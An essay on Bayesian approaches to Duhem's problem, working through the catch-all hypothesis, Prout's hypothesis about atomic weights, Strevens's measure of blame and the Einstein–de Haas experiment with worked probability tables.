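This all assumes that somebody can estimate r, although the catch-all includes theories that nobody has thought of. The statistician G. A. Barnard raised this problem with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962 and again as Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). The probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to one only if the set is complete, and Barnard denied that scientists can ever list every hypothesis that might explain their data.

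In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Wesley Salmon (1990) called the probability of a result E on the catch-all "utterly intractable", because estimating it would require predicting the future history of science. Some undiscovered theory in the catch-all no doubt entails E, but that does not determine how probable E is on all the undiscovered theories together.

Salmon gives an example of what can go wrong. Around 1830 the Scottish physicist David Brewster found that certain gases absorb light of one particular colour but let through light of almost the same colour. Most physicists by then thought that light was a wave, while Brewster still believed that it was a stream of particles, but neither theory could explain the missing colours. The explanation came only with the overthrow of classical physics in the twentieth century. A physicist in the 1830s who reasoned like Dorling's astronomer would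 have noticed that the known rival did no better and blamed some auxiliary hypothesis, when in fact both hard cores were wrong, at least as physicists then understood them.

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, identifies the low probability of E on the catch-all as the key assumption in Dorling's solution. On the subjective Bayesian account, astronomers may assign this low probability merely because they see no plausible rival that predicts E. Mayo also notes that swapping T and A in the assumptions reverses the verdict. Dorling's figure of 2 per cent allowed for unknown rivals, but astronomers in 1853 had no way of knowing what an unknown theory of gravity would predict about the Moon.

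The objection is right that nobody can know r accurately, but an accurate value is not always necessary. Suppose an astronomer has Dorling's priors and thinks E has a one in twenty chance of occurring if A is false. T then remains more probable than not as long as the probability of E, given that T is false and A is true, is below about 0.27. Dorling's estimate was 0.001, so it could be too low by a factor of more than 200 without changing the verdict. It seems reasonable to think that the true alternative to Newton had less than a one in four chance of producing just this acceleration unaided. If the astronomer is 99 per cent sure of A, however, the probability has to be below 0.004, which is only four times Dorling's estimate, and nobody could claim to know that much about theories that do not exist yet. The catch-all is therefore a serious problem only for people who were almost certain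 of A to begin with.

### Doing without the catch-all

Salmon's own solution was to stop assessing theories one at a time and to compare the theories that scientists have actually proposed. If T1 and T2 are two such theories, the odds form of Bayes' rule becomes:

P(T1 | E) / P(T2 | E) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(E | T1) / P(E | T2)]

The catch-all no longer appears. If E is unlikely on one of the theories, its supporters look for an auxiliary hypothesis that would make E likely, and Salmon calls the result a plausible scenario. They then have to ask how probable it was, before E was taken into account, that the theory and the scenario were both true.

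In the sixteenth century, nobody could detect the yearly shift in the stars' positions that should occur if the Earth goes round the Sun. Supporters of Nicolaus Copernicus had to suppose the stars were almost unimaginably far away. Tycho Brahe had the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circle a stationary Earth, so he expected no shift. Suppose an astronomer found the two systems equally plausible at the start, but gave the stars only a 1 in 20 chance of being that distant if Copernicus was right. The missing shift then favours Brahe by 20 to 1. Salmon thought Brahe's system was the best available until Newton. The stars really are that far away, so careful reasoning about the known theories led to the wrong one.

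The price of Salmon's rule is that it does not say how probable any theory is, as he acknowledged. An astronomer can learn that Newton's theory is still far ahead of a particular rival after Adams's correction, since both theories need A to be false. But that does not settle whether to believe Newton's theory at all, and in the 1830s a physicist could have ranked the wave theory of light well above the particle theory when both needed replacing. Mayo reports the philosopher John Earman's worry that Bayesian decision theory cannot run on such comparisons, because anyone weighing up a decision needs actual probabilities. She adds that Salmon's rule shifts the weight onto the priors. If two theories with their scenarios both entail E, the evidence cannot change which of them a scientist prefers, so everything depends on how plausible they seemed before. (The objection that these priors are arbitrary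 is a separate one.)

Hellman (1997), in *Bayes and Beyond*, kept the full Bayesian analysis of Duhem's problem, despite what he saw as its limitations, and applied it to the protective belt around reasonably successful theories. *Beyond Bayesianism* (1999) replied that this analysis cannot explain why blaming auxiliary hypotheses is generally a good policy. A Bayesian would need some reason to think that scientists' priors usually fall in the range where the policy is justified, and objective priors alone would not provide one. A Bayesian would also have to show that r is usually small.

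One of Dorling's arguments about quantum theory may help a little. Calculations from the theory had matched measurements of a tiny shift in the energy levels of hydrogen to many decimal places. Dorling argued that any rival still worth considering must agree with quantum theory on all of those places, and so would probably agree on the next one too. By the same reasoning, the surviving rivals to a very successful theory should usually make the same predictions. When one of those predictions fails, most of the rivals will have failed too, so r will be small. This seems a fair reason to expect a protective belt to work well when scientists run tests similar to those the theory has already passed. The reason is much weaker when they test the theory somewhere new, where its rivals may make different predictions.

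Other philosophers have tried to model what happens when somebody thinks of a new theory. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of doctors who learn of a new disease. They take it out of the catch-all "some unknown disease", which then covers only the unknown diseases that remain. In Duhem's problem, such a discovery can greatly change the credences. Suppose that, after the failure has left the credence in T at 0.897, somebody invents a theory that predicts E exactly, and astronomers decide it should have had half of their original credence in not-T. Then r was really about 10, and the credence in T should be 0.36, with no new observation. Something similar happened with Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. For decades astronomers blamed unseen matter near the Sun, until Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure in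 1915.

This approach drops the assumption that scientists start with a complete list of possibilities and only have to update on the evidence. Credences become provisional, because they depend on which theories people have thought of so far. Bayes' rule also does not determine how much credence a new theory should get. As Hartmann observes, putting new theories in the old catch-all does not solve this, since scientists know nothing about them in advance. He adds that economists and philosophers have studied how people should respond to new possibilities, but that nobody has yet applied their work to changes of scientific theory.

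Hartmann has studied, with Richard Dawid and Jan Sprenger, the related question of whether the failure to find any alternative to a theory is evidence for it. Supporters of string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics with little direct evidence behind it, sometimes argue that it is. The three philosophers proved that such a failure raises the credence in a theory under fairly weak conditions. Scientists must be unsure how many alternatives exist, and they must think that the more alternatives there are, the less likely the theory is to be true and the less likely it is that nobody has found one.

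Suppose a physicist thinks a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many. She gives it a 0.9 chance of being true if it has none and a 0.1 chance if it has many, so her credence in it is 0.5. If the chance of finding no alternative is 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, the failure to find one raises her credence to 0.7. If hardly anyone has looked, the chance of finding none will be almost the same in both cases, and her credence will barely change.

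This is a principled way to reason about unknown theories, but it concerns how many there are, while r depends on what they predict. A physicist who became convinced that Newton's theory had few alternatives would assign T a higher prior. But the failure would still divide the odds on T by 1 + r o(A), and the physicist would have learned nothing about r.

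## Prout's hypothesis and where the starting probabilities come from

In the Moon's case, T survived because hardly any rival could explain the observation. In *Scientific Reasoning: The Bayesian Approach*, Howson and Urbach applied Dorling's method to a case in which the rival does equally well whether A is true or false, so r is 1. Whether T survives then depends much more on how sure scientists were of T and A beforehand. The book went through three editions between 1989 and 2005, according to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*.

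They took the example from Lakatos and claimed, in a passage Mayo quotes, that "the questions left unanswered by Lakatos are answered with the help of Bayes's theorem". On their account, a claim deserves protection for as long as its probability stays high, so nobody has to decree which claim belongs in the hard core or when to stop protecting it.

### Chlorine at 35.83

In 1815 the physician William Prout suggested, in an anonymous paper, that the atoms of other elements are clusters of hydrogen atoms. If so, every element's atomic weight (the weight of its atom relative to a hydrogen atom) should be a whole number. Many of the measured weights were close to whole numbers, but chlorine's was 35.83.

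Prout worked from the densities of gases, since equal volumes of different gases contain equal numbers of molecules. The published densities, listed in Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis*, fit his hypothesis poorly. Dividing them by hydrogen's gives about 13.3 for nitrogen, 15.1 for oxygen and 34 for chlorine. Prout replaced the published figure for hydrogen with a lower one and corrected the others slightly, which made nitrogen 14 and oxygen 16. For chlorine he started from Humphry Davy's measurement of hydrogen chloride gas. The text in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* shows that he raised this measurement by about half a per cent, arguing that similar measurements of oxygen and nitrogen had been wrong in that proportion. This made chlorine 36. Without the half-per-cent correction, the same calculation gives 35.83.

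Lakatos described a conflict between Prout's programme and the chemistry of its time. In his version, Prout knew that many atomic weights did not fit his hypothesis and blamed impure samples, and his followers set out to overthrow the accepted methods of purifying elements. Lakatos admitted in a footnote that this was a reconstruction, and that the real Prout denied there were any anomalies and gave chlorine an atomic weight of exactly 36.

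### The calculation

Howson and Urbach's T is the claim that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. A is the claim that the measurements were accurate enough and the samples pure enough to give the true weight, and E is the measured weight of 35.83. They set the prior for T at 0.9 because Prout and his ally Thomas Thomson were convinced of it. They set A at only 0.6 because, as Chalmers (1999) explains in *What is this thing called Science?*, chemists knew that their samples might be impure and that different measurements of the same element gave different weights. Like Dorling, Howson and Urbach treated T and A as independent.

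If T and A are both true, E cannot happen. If T is false, Howson and Urbach supposed that atomic weights fall anywhere between one whole number and the next with equal probability. A result within a band 0.01 wide around 35.83 then has a probability of 0.01, whether A is true or not. If T is true and A false, errors scatter the results around whole numbers, so results near a whole number are more common than results far from one. Since 35.83 is fairly close to 36, they raised its probability to 0.02. Hermann (2013), in *Probabilidade e raciocínio científico*, goes through the steps, which come to this:

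| Possibility | Prior | Probability of E | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0082 | 1 |

Credence in Prout's hypothesis (T) drops from 0.9 to 0.878, and credence in the reliability of the measurements (A) drops from 0.6 to 0.073. Howson and Urbach concluded that Prout and Thomson were reasonable to keep the hypothesis and doubt the measurements. They added that the exact priors matter little, since a chemist who starts with 0.7 in T ends with about 0.65 in T and 0.21 in A.

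The figure of 0.02 matters more than it seems to. Let m be the number of times more probable E is if T is true and A false than if T is false. The odds on T then change like this:

o'(T) = m × P(not-A) × o(T)

This is the formula for a crucial experiment, with m added. The result multiplies the odds on T by 0.8 if m is 2 and by 0.4 if m is 1. The next table covers both values of m and several starting points.

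| Prior for T | Prior for A | T after E (m = 2) | A after E (m = 2) | T after E (m = 1) | A after E (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.878 | 0.073 | 0.783 | 0.130 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.651 | 0.209 | 0.483 | 0.310 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.643 | 0.321 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.829 | 0.041 | 0.863 |

With m at 1, a chemist who starts with a probability of 0.7 for T no longer thinks T more probable than not after learning that chlorine's measured atomic weight is 35.83. By setting m to 2, Howson and Urbach in effect treat 35.83 as a near miss to 36. On that assumption, a chemist who thought the measurements probably inaccurate, with a credence in A below a half, should even have become more confident in T on learning this result.

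The doubling also looks a little too large. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the whole number, m cannot exceed about 1.4 for a result 0.17 away, however wide the curve is, because a narrow curve makes an error of 0.17 rare and a wide one spreads the probability over many other values. With that limit and the original priors, the final probability of T is at most 0.84. Prout and Thomson would still have been reasonable to keep the hypothesis, but more because they started out so sure of it than because the rival failed.

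### Who gave Prout 0.9

Howson and Urbach's prior fits Prout and Thomson, but not chemists in general. *The Duhem Problem* objects that chemists on the Continent were always sceptical, and that Howson and Urbach should probably have used a much lower prior. But Howson and Urbach were trying to explain why Prout and Thomson kept the hypothesis, so they were right to use those two men's credences. The calculation cannot show that chemists as a whole should have kept it.

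Even what most chemists thought of the hypothesis is hard to establish. Hermann justifies the 0.9 on the grounds that most chemists accepted the hypothesis around 1860, but then writes, following Howson and Urbach, that accumulating measurements had completely discredited it by about that date. The historian Merz (1906) wrote that chemists repeatedly abandoned and revived the hypothesis during the nineteenth century.

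*The Duhem Problem* also raises a more interesting objection. Prout's supporters believed him because so many measured weights were nearly whole numbers, but chemists had obtained those weights by much the same methods as chlorine's. Methods good enough to suggest the hypothesis should have been good enough to refute it. This objection is partly right. If A covers all the measurements, and the chlorine result lowers the probability of A to 0.073, a follower of Prout can no longer rely on the other weights as much as before.

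Rough measurements can show that atomic weights cluster near whole numbers without being precise enough to show that a particular element's weight isn't a whole number. Suppose typical errors were around 0.1 or 0.2. If ten elements all came out within 0.2 of a whole number, that would be strong evidence for a pattern, because the chance of it with randomly scattered weights is about 1 in 10,000. But the same errors could easily turn a true weight of 36 into a measured 35.83.

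That defence was much weaker by 1860, when the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had measured chlorine at about 35.5, declared Prout's theory unfounded. Errors that scatter around whole numbers are least likely to produce a result halfway between two of them, so m is now below 1. Suppose a chemist of 1860 still gave T a probability of 0.9, but also gave A 0.9 because techniques had improved, and put the probability of Stas's result at 0.005 if T was true and A false. The chemist's credence in T then falls to 0.31, but credence in A falls only to 0.62.

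The Swiss chemist Jean Charles Galissard de Marignac was not persuaded. He accepted that Stas's experiments were perfectly exact, but thought nobody had ruled out imperfect methods as the cause of the differences. In 1886 the English chemist William Crookes suggested that some accepted atomic weights were only averages.

### Protecting a false claim

Crookes was right that measured atomic weights are averages. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school, which included the chemist Frederick Soddy, found that an element can have atoms of different weights, called isotopes. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which gives the average of 35.45 that the Linda Hall Library quotes. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary purification would not have separated them. Soddy compared the chemists' exact weights to the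 average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

So T was false as Howson and Urbach stated it, and A was false too, because the figure of 35.83 was wrong by nearly 0.4. The follower of Prout in their example gave a posterior probability of about 0.05 to both being false. The follower's credences could still be rational in the Bayesian sense, because someone who is right to have a credence of 0.878 in a claim should expect roughly one in eight such claims to be false, and nobody in 1815 had evidence that would have justified a different answer.

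Lakatos went further and held that "there never was any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme". He could say this partly because he worded the theory differently. His version concerned pure, homogeneous elements, and chlorine turned out to be a mixture. So on his version, the mistaken assumption was that a given series of purifying procedures leaves a single pure substance. Eminent people had been confident of such assumptions. James Clerk Maxwell sided with Stas in 1871, arguing that all hydrogen molecules must weigh the same, since otherwise chemists could separate the heavier from the lighter, and nobody could.

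A Bayesian can adopt a looser T, such as the claim that atoms are built out of a few common units, which has held up very well. But the looser claim no longer entails that chlorine's weight is a whole number, so E does not refute T and A together and the calculation has to start again. It would be a mistake to calculate the effect of the failure on the loose version and then treat that version's success as vindicating the strict one. Stas was right about the claim he tested, since even the weights of single isotopes are not exact multiples of hydrogen's, because atomic nuclei lose a little mass when they form.

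### The homework problem

Mayo thinks that calculations like this only look like solutions. Given an episode in which scientists blamed A, the Bayesian has to find priors and likelihoods that lead to that verdict. She compares this to a homework assignment in which the student knows the answer and has to supply the working. If the scientists had blamed T, a Bayesian could have supplied working for that too by swapping the numbers for T and A.

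Prout's case needs no artificial exchange. The bottom row of the second table could describe a sceptical Continental chemist who starts with a probability of 0.3 for T and 0.9 for A and, using the same likelihoods as Prout, ends up with 0.08 for T and 0.83 for A. Both follow Bayes' rule, but Prout blames the measurements while the sceptic blames Prout's hypothesis. The calculation therefore doesn't solve Duhem's problem, if that problem is to find out which assumption is false.

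According to Mayo, Worrall raised similar criticisms in 1993. She also quotes John Earman, who in 1992 called the Bayesian treatment a "highly qualified success" because it represents Duhem's problem in an illuminating way, though he agreed that it does not solve the problem. Mayo doubts that it is even illuminating. Duhem had already written that a physicist who blames one proposition relies on the accuracy of all the others, and that the conclusion is only as good as the physicist's confidence in them. Mayo sees no gain in putting a number on that confidence.

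Howson and Urbach went further, claiming that their model was "essentially correct" because it agreed with what scientists had done in such cases. Mayo's objection seems decisive against this claim. If a Bayesian may choose the priors after seeing the verdict, agreement with the verdict is nearly guaranteed, and it supports the model no more than an excuse invented afterwards supports a theory. The agreement would give the model some support if historians had first estimated the credences from letters and papers, and the calculation had then given the right verdict. Howson and Urbach did appeal to such evidence for their 0.9 and 0.6, but nobody could derive a factor of two from Prout's correspondence.

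Lakatos complained that probabilism "never generated a programme of historiographical reconstruction". Dorling, Howson and Urbach have since supplied some reconstructions, but Hartmann thinks Bayesianism has progressed more in analysing how scientists reason than in writing their history.

### Probability as a logic of consistency

In *A Logic of Induction*, Howson (1997) replied to Mayo that when a Bayesian describes a historical episode, the priors are meant to represent what the people involved actually believed. He agreed that when a Bayesian instead says what people ought to believe, the theory places no constraint on the priors. He denied that this was a fault, because deductive logic does not supply its own premises either. Deductive logic shows which beliefs are consistent with one another, and he argued, following the mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, that the rules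 of probability do the same for degrees of belief.

This reply has some force. A chemist who learns E cannot stay 0.9 sure of Prout's hypothesis and 0.6 sure of the measurements. Given E, the two cannot both be true, so the credences in them cannot add up to more than 1. Someone who insists on 0.9 for T must lower their credence in A to 0.1 or less, whatever their priors. So Mayo's homework assignment does not always have an answer, and a scientist who ignores the failed prediction altogether is making a mistake that Bayesians can identify.

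But anyone who draws the comparison with deduction also concedes most of what Mayo wanted. If Bayesian logic leaves Duhem's problem as open as deduction does until somebody supplies the priors, it has only moved the problem to the choice of priors. Howson accepted that a sufficiently perverse Bayesian could consistently doubt that a bomb destroyed the airliner Pan Am 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, despite overwhelming evidence. He argued that evidence never completely settles whether a theory is true, so any honest account of uncertain reasoning must leave some room for personal opinion.

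Mayo (1997) was not persuaded, and explained why in *Response to Howson and Laudan*. If Howson told her his degree of belief in a hypothesis, she would want to know whether it was warranted, and its consistency with his other beliefs would not show that. She also cited the philosopher Kevin Kelly's remark that people usually call a method a solution only if its answers are reliably correct. Her own approach is to test the suspected assumption separately and severely, without assigning it a prior probability.

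Mayo is right that consistency does not make a belief warranted. But it can still be useful to replace the question of which assumption is false with smaller, easier ones, such as how often chemists' measurements of the same element disagree, and by how much. Chalmers objects that the subjective view puts priors beyond criticism, since they record how strongly each scientist happens to believe something. His objection seems too strong for the prior of 0.6 on A, because the reasons for it were chemical, and another chemist could have disputed them by repeating the analyses. It applies better to the 0.9 for T. Yet the rules of probability do not oblige anyone to change a prior on hearing such reasons, so the standards for criticising priors have to come from elsewhere.

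### Robustness and convergence

One way to reduce the role of priors is to show that many of them lead to the same verdict. For Prout's case the ratio of the two posteriors has a simple form:

P(T | E) / P(A | E) = m × o(T) / o(A)

If m is 2, T ends up more probable than A for anyone whose prior odds on T were more than half their prior odds on A. If A starts at 0.6, any prior for T above about 0.43 is enough. A chemist who is unsure whether their credence in T is nearer 0.7 or 0.9 can therefore decide what to doubt first without settling that question. The result doesn't help in an argument with the sceptic, whose priors of 0.3 for T and 0.9 for A are well outside the range. Robustness can show that a verdict doesn't depend on the exact priors, but someone still has to say which priors are plausible.

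Bayesians also hope that evidence will eventually bring people's credences together. Chalmers explains the idea with two scientists who disagree about a theory that predicts a surprising result. Suppose one gives the theory a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and they agree that the result is certain if the theory is true and has a probability of 0.1 if it is false. When the prediction comes true, their credences rise to 0.99 and 0.53. After a second similar success they rise to 0.999 and 0.92, so the gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.08.

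The example works because the two scientists agree about the likelihoods. In Duhem's problem, scientists often disagree about them, because the probability of E on T depends on how far each scientist trusts A. Suppose two chemists both start with a credence of 0.7 in Prout's hypothesis, but one has a credence of 0.4 that the measurements are reliable and the other 0.9. With m at 2, the measured weight of 35.83 for chlorine raises the first chemist's credence in T to 0.74 and lowers the second's to 0.32. More results of the same kind will not bring their credences together unless their opinions of the measurements also change.

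Mathematicians have proved general theorems under which opinions merge as evidence accumulates, provided that people agree at the start about which claims have a probability of zero. Howson himself warned against relying on them, because they describe what happens in the limit and not how long it takes. They also hold only "with probability one", which he took to mean that people are certain beforehand that their opinions will merge, not that they definitely will. He doubted that the theorems do much to make Bayesian conclusions objective. Forty-five years after Prout's paper, Stas and Marignac agreed that Stas's experiments were exact but drew opposite conclusions from them.

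## Measuring how much blame falls on the central theory

Scientists who agree on every prior and likelihood can agree on how far to believe T after a failed prediction, but they may still disagree about how much of the change in their credence was blame for the failure. Michael Strevens raised this problem in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He pointed out that E usually contains more information than the fact that T and A are not both true, and that the posterior depends on all of it. Someone who thinks Duhem's problem has no solution can accept that the credence in Newton's theory should have fallen from 0.9 to 0.897, and still ask how much of the fall was due to the refutation. Strevens therefore charged that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question.

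He illustrated the point with a story about an imaginary scientist called Newstein, in which the evidence that refutes a conjunction also bears on the theory in another way. In a simple case of this kind, a trustworthy laboratory sends a letter reporting that T and A cannot both be true, and that a separate experiment favours T by 20 to 1. On priors of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, the letter raises the credence in T to 0.986. The refutation alone would lower the credence in T, so the rise comes entirely from the separate experiment.

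### Conditioning on the refutation alone

Strevens's remedy was to work out what would happen if scientists learned only that T and A are not both true. Call this claim N. If T is true, N can be true only if A is false, so the probability of N given T is 1 − P(A | T). If T is false, N is certain. Overall, N has a probability of 1 − P(A | T) P(T). Bayes' rule then gives the new credence in T, written Q(T):

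Q(T) = P(T) (1 − P(A | T)) / (1 − P(A | T) P(T))

Swapping T and A gives the formula for A. With Dorling's priors, and with T and A independent, Q(T) is 0.36/0.46, or 0.783, and Q(A) is 0.06/0.46, or 0.130. Dorling's own figures were 0.897 and 0.003.

In terms of odds the formula is simpler still:

odds on T after N = o(T) × P(not-A | T)

So the refutation multiplies the odds on T by the prior probability that A is false given T. If T and A are independent, this is Dorling's formula for a crucial experiment. Dorling took it to describe only that kind of test, but Strevens in effect used it to measure blame in every kind.

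A refutation alone lowers the credence in T, unless T was already certain or A was certain to be false if T was true. It never changes which of T and A is more probable. An astronomer who starts with credence 0.6 in T and 0.9 in A ends with 0.130 in T and 0.783 in A, whereas Dorling's formulas give 0.56 and 0.067. So Dorling's most surprising result, that the more probable hypothesis can lose far more credence, comes from what E shows beyond the refutation.

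Strevens also used the measure to distinguish what he called glorious rescues of a theory from desperate ones.

### What the actual result adds

The step from Strevens's figure to Dorling's is one more application of Bayes' rule. Once scientists know N, the possibilities that remain are that T is true and A false, or that T is false. Learning exactly what happened then changes the odds like this:

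odds on T after E = (odds on T after N) × P(E | T, not-A) / P(E | not-T)

In the Moon's case the odds after N are 3.6. The observed acceleration has a probability of 0.05 if T is true and A false, and about 0.0206 if T is false, so the last factor is about 2.4. That raises the odds to 8.7 and the credence back up to 0.897. The factor is above 1 because the acceleration was very unlikely if A and one of T's rivals were true.

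Three failures with the same priors, 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, show how different the last factor can be:

| Result | T after N alone | Factor from the rest of E | T after E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon's acceleration, Dorling's figures | 0.783 | 2.4 | 0.897 |
| Chlorine at 35.83, Howson and Urbach's figures | 0.783 | 2 | 0.878 |
| Moon's acceleration, if every rival predicted it exactly | 0.783 | 0.08 | 0.225 |

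Strevens's measure assigns the theory the same amount of blame in all three rows. In the bottom row, the theory loses most of its credence because its rivals were right, rather than because it was refuted jointly with an auxiliary hypothesis.

### A failed prediction that raised confidence

The rest of E can outweigh the refutation. Dorling's example was the Einstein–de Haas experiment, whose history is more complicated than he described.

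Galison (1982), in *Theoretical Predispositions in Experimental Physics*, traced measurements of the link between magnetism and rotation from 1915 to 1925. Einstein and de Haas hung a small iron cylinder on a fibre inside a coil and reversed the current in time with the cylinder's natural swing, so that even a weak twist built up. They measured the swing with a beam of light reflected from a mirror on the cylinder, and from its size worked out how much rotation went with a given amount of magnetism. Physicists express this as a number, g, which is larger when there is less rotation. If the iron's magnetism comes from orbiting electrons, g is 1. Einstein and de Haas reported 1.02, give or take 0.10, after discarding three readings that would have raised the figure by about 5 per cent.

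Other physicists then got different values. Samuel Barnett measured the reverse effect, the magnetism produced by spinning a steel rod, and got 2.3. John Stewart got 2.0 in 1918 and Emil Beck got 1.8 in 1919. Einstein visited Beck and told de Haas that a really good experimentalist had found only half the expected effect. According to the Einstein Papers Project, de Haas was reluctant to accept the new values, but the evidence for 2 eventually became overwhelming, and physicists concluded that the original experiment had been flawed.

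The prediction was that g is 1, but the result was near 2. With Dorling's odds of 1,000 to 1 against any unknown cause (A), the refutation alone lowers a physicist's credence in the theory of circulating currents (T) from 0.5 to about 0.001, which is nearly as much blame as a theory can take. If the probability of E was close to 1 given T and an unknown cause, and 1 in 10,000 given the rivals, the rest of E multiplies the odds on T by 10,000 and raises the credence to about 0.91.

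Galison's history makes both of Dorling's estimates look doubtful. Physicists could think of causes that might alter the size of the effect. Barnett mentioned in 1917 that g would be larger if positive charges were circulating as well as electrons. Stewart adopted this explanation after rejecting the idea that the rotating electrons do not pass on all their reaction to the iron. So the odds on A were probably much lower than 1,000 to 1, which favours T. If they were 4 to 1, and a false A had only a 1 in 10 chance of bringing g near 2, the credence in T would rise from 0.5 to 0.995.

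The figure of 1 in 10,000 matters more, and it seems too low for any single apparatus. On Galison's estimates, a cylinder only 1 per cent out of line with the coil would feel a twist from the Earth's magnetic field some two thousand times as strong as the effect itself. Physicists had to cancel the Earth's field very precisely, and a badly adjusted apparatus could have swung the cylinder whether or not magnetism had anything to do with rotation. If the probability of E on the rivals was 1 in 100, and A really was as certain as Dorling supposed, the odds on T would have fallen tenfold instead of rising. In general a failed prediction raises the credence in T only if

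P(not-A | T) × P(E | T, not-A) > P(E | not-T)

Given T, the probability that A would fail and lead to this result must have been higher than the probability of the result if T were false. The best reason to think so was that different methods agreed. Stewart noticed that his value was close to the one Barnett had obtained by spinning a rod, and the two apparatuses were unlikely to have the same fault.

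The theory that these experiments supported differs somewhat from the one that survived. *Revisiting the Einstein-de Haas Experiment* (San Miguel and Pallandre, 2024) explains that the value of 2 reflects the electron's spin, which physicists had not yet discovered when Einstein and de Haas did their experiment. Spin is a property of the electron itself, not a current flowing around an atom. The experiments were good evidence that magnetism is associated with rotation but poor evidence that orbiting electrons are responsible, although nobody at the time could have separated the two claims so clearly.

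### Fitelson and Waterman's objection

Strevens had simplified the problem by treating the whole effect of E on T as though it came from refuting the conjunction. Written out, the idealisation is:

P(T | E) = P(T | N)

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005) that the assumption is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem.

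How strong it is follows from the odds formula. The two sides are equal only if the last factor is exactly 1, which means that

P(E | T, not-A) = P(E | not-T)

The idealisation requires E to be as probable if T is true and A false as it is on the catch-all as a whole. If it also holds for A, then E must be equally probable in all three possibilities the refutation leaves open, and so cannot favour any of them over the others. Holt's experiment on quantum correlations meets this condition, because its result was certain in all three cases. The Moon's acceleration does not, since the probabilities 0.05 and 0.0206 differ by more than a factor of two. In the Einstein–de Haas case, the probabilities differ by a factor of thousands.

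Strevens replied the same year. He can hardly have meant the equation as a general truth, since he had criticised Dorling on the grounds that E usually carries other information. The better defence is that Q(T) measures one part of the effect of E, and the idealisation is needed only to treat that part as the whole. In their 2007 rejoinder, *Comparative Bayesian Confirmation and the Quine–Duhem Problem*, Fitelson and Waterman granted that the reply was by and large useful, but not that it had dealt with their most important worries, and they put a revised challenge to Strevens. The dispute was about how much philosophers can learn about real cases from a measure whose simplest use requires such a special condition. It did not concern the formula for Q(T) or the conditions under which it equals the posterior, since both are theorems of probability.

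Fitelson and Waterman's objection seems decisive against using 0.783 as the credence that the astronomers should have had, but much weaker against using it as a measure of blame. Any E that refutes the conjunction can be split into N and whatever else E shows, and the two factors always multiply to give the right posterior.

Another difficulty is that the blame can be split in more than one way. Suppose the astronomer learns that the predicted acceleration did not occur, and not merely that T and A are not both true. This is slightly more informative, because the predicted result could have occurred by luck even if the theory or the auxiliary hypothesis were false. On Dorling's figures, the credence in T is then 0.777 instead of 0.783. But if the prediction was so vague that it would have come true half the time when A was false, and r stays at 1/50, the credence is 0.694. So the amount of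 blame depends on whether the astronomer updates on the refutation of the conjunction or on the absence of the predicted result. Strevens's choice of the conjunction is reasonable, since the conjunction raises Duhem's problem, but it is not the only option.

### Two questions about one failure

Dorling's posterior is the probability of T given everything the result shows. Strevens's measure is how much the refutation by itself should lower the credence in T. People deciding what to believe need the posterior, since otherwise they would be ignoring part of what they know. If they have learned only that something in a long derivation is wrong, and not what happened instead, the two methods give the same result.

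Dietrich and Honenberger distinguish a logical form of Duhem's problem, which has no solution, from an epistemic form, in which scientists have further information about the system they are testing. Strevens adds the least a Bayesian can to the logical form, namely the prior probability of the central theory T and the probability of the auxiliary hypotheses A given T. Dorling also adds the probability of the evidence E in each case where T, A or both are false, including the case where the true theory is one nobody has thought of.

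Strevens's measure can therefore be calculated without estimating r, which is a practical advantage. Mayo's and Salmon's doubts about the catch-all apply only to the factor that comes from the rest of E. On Dorling's assumptions, that factor is 2.5 if no rival could explain the acceleration without an outside influence (r = 0), and 1 if E is as probable on the rivals when A is true as when A is false (r = 1). So astronomers who distrusted the 2 per cent estimate of r, but were sure that r was no more than 1, could still have concluded that their credence in Newton's theory should be between 0.783 and 0.9. It would fall below 0.783 only if a rival predicted E better than chance (r > 1).

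Later comparisons disagree about which solution is better. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* concludes that Dorling's is preferable, while *Exploration into Duhem 'Problem with Bayesian Approach'* finds Strevens's more objective and more rational. For someone asking what to believe, Dorling's is preferable, for the reason already given. Strevens's rests on fewer credences, but it is less clear that it is more objective, since P(T) and P(A | T) are as personal as any others.

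### When trust in A depends on T

The figures of 0.783 and 0.130 both assume that T and A are independent. Dorling thought this assumption was correct for the Moon and did not matter much in general. He admitted that it fails for some cases as first described. For example, if Freud blames the parents' denial on repression, the probability of that explanation depends on whether his theory is true. Dorling proposed restating A so that it no longer depends on T. In this case, A would specify the circumstances in which the parents would be unable to admit the truth, without using Freud's theory. He added that the analysis also works without independence, though the formulas become more complicated.

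Strevens thought that independence usually fails inside a working research programme. His example was an apparatus that has often confirmed T. Scientists trust it partly because its readings have agreed with T, so if they came to think T was false, they would also trust the apparatus less.

In 1917, Barnett's magnetism experiments gave values of g between 1.1 and 1.4. Galison reports that Barnett took their closeness to the theory's value of 1 as a sign that his measurements were sound. That value was wrong for iron, and so were the measurements that seemed to support it.

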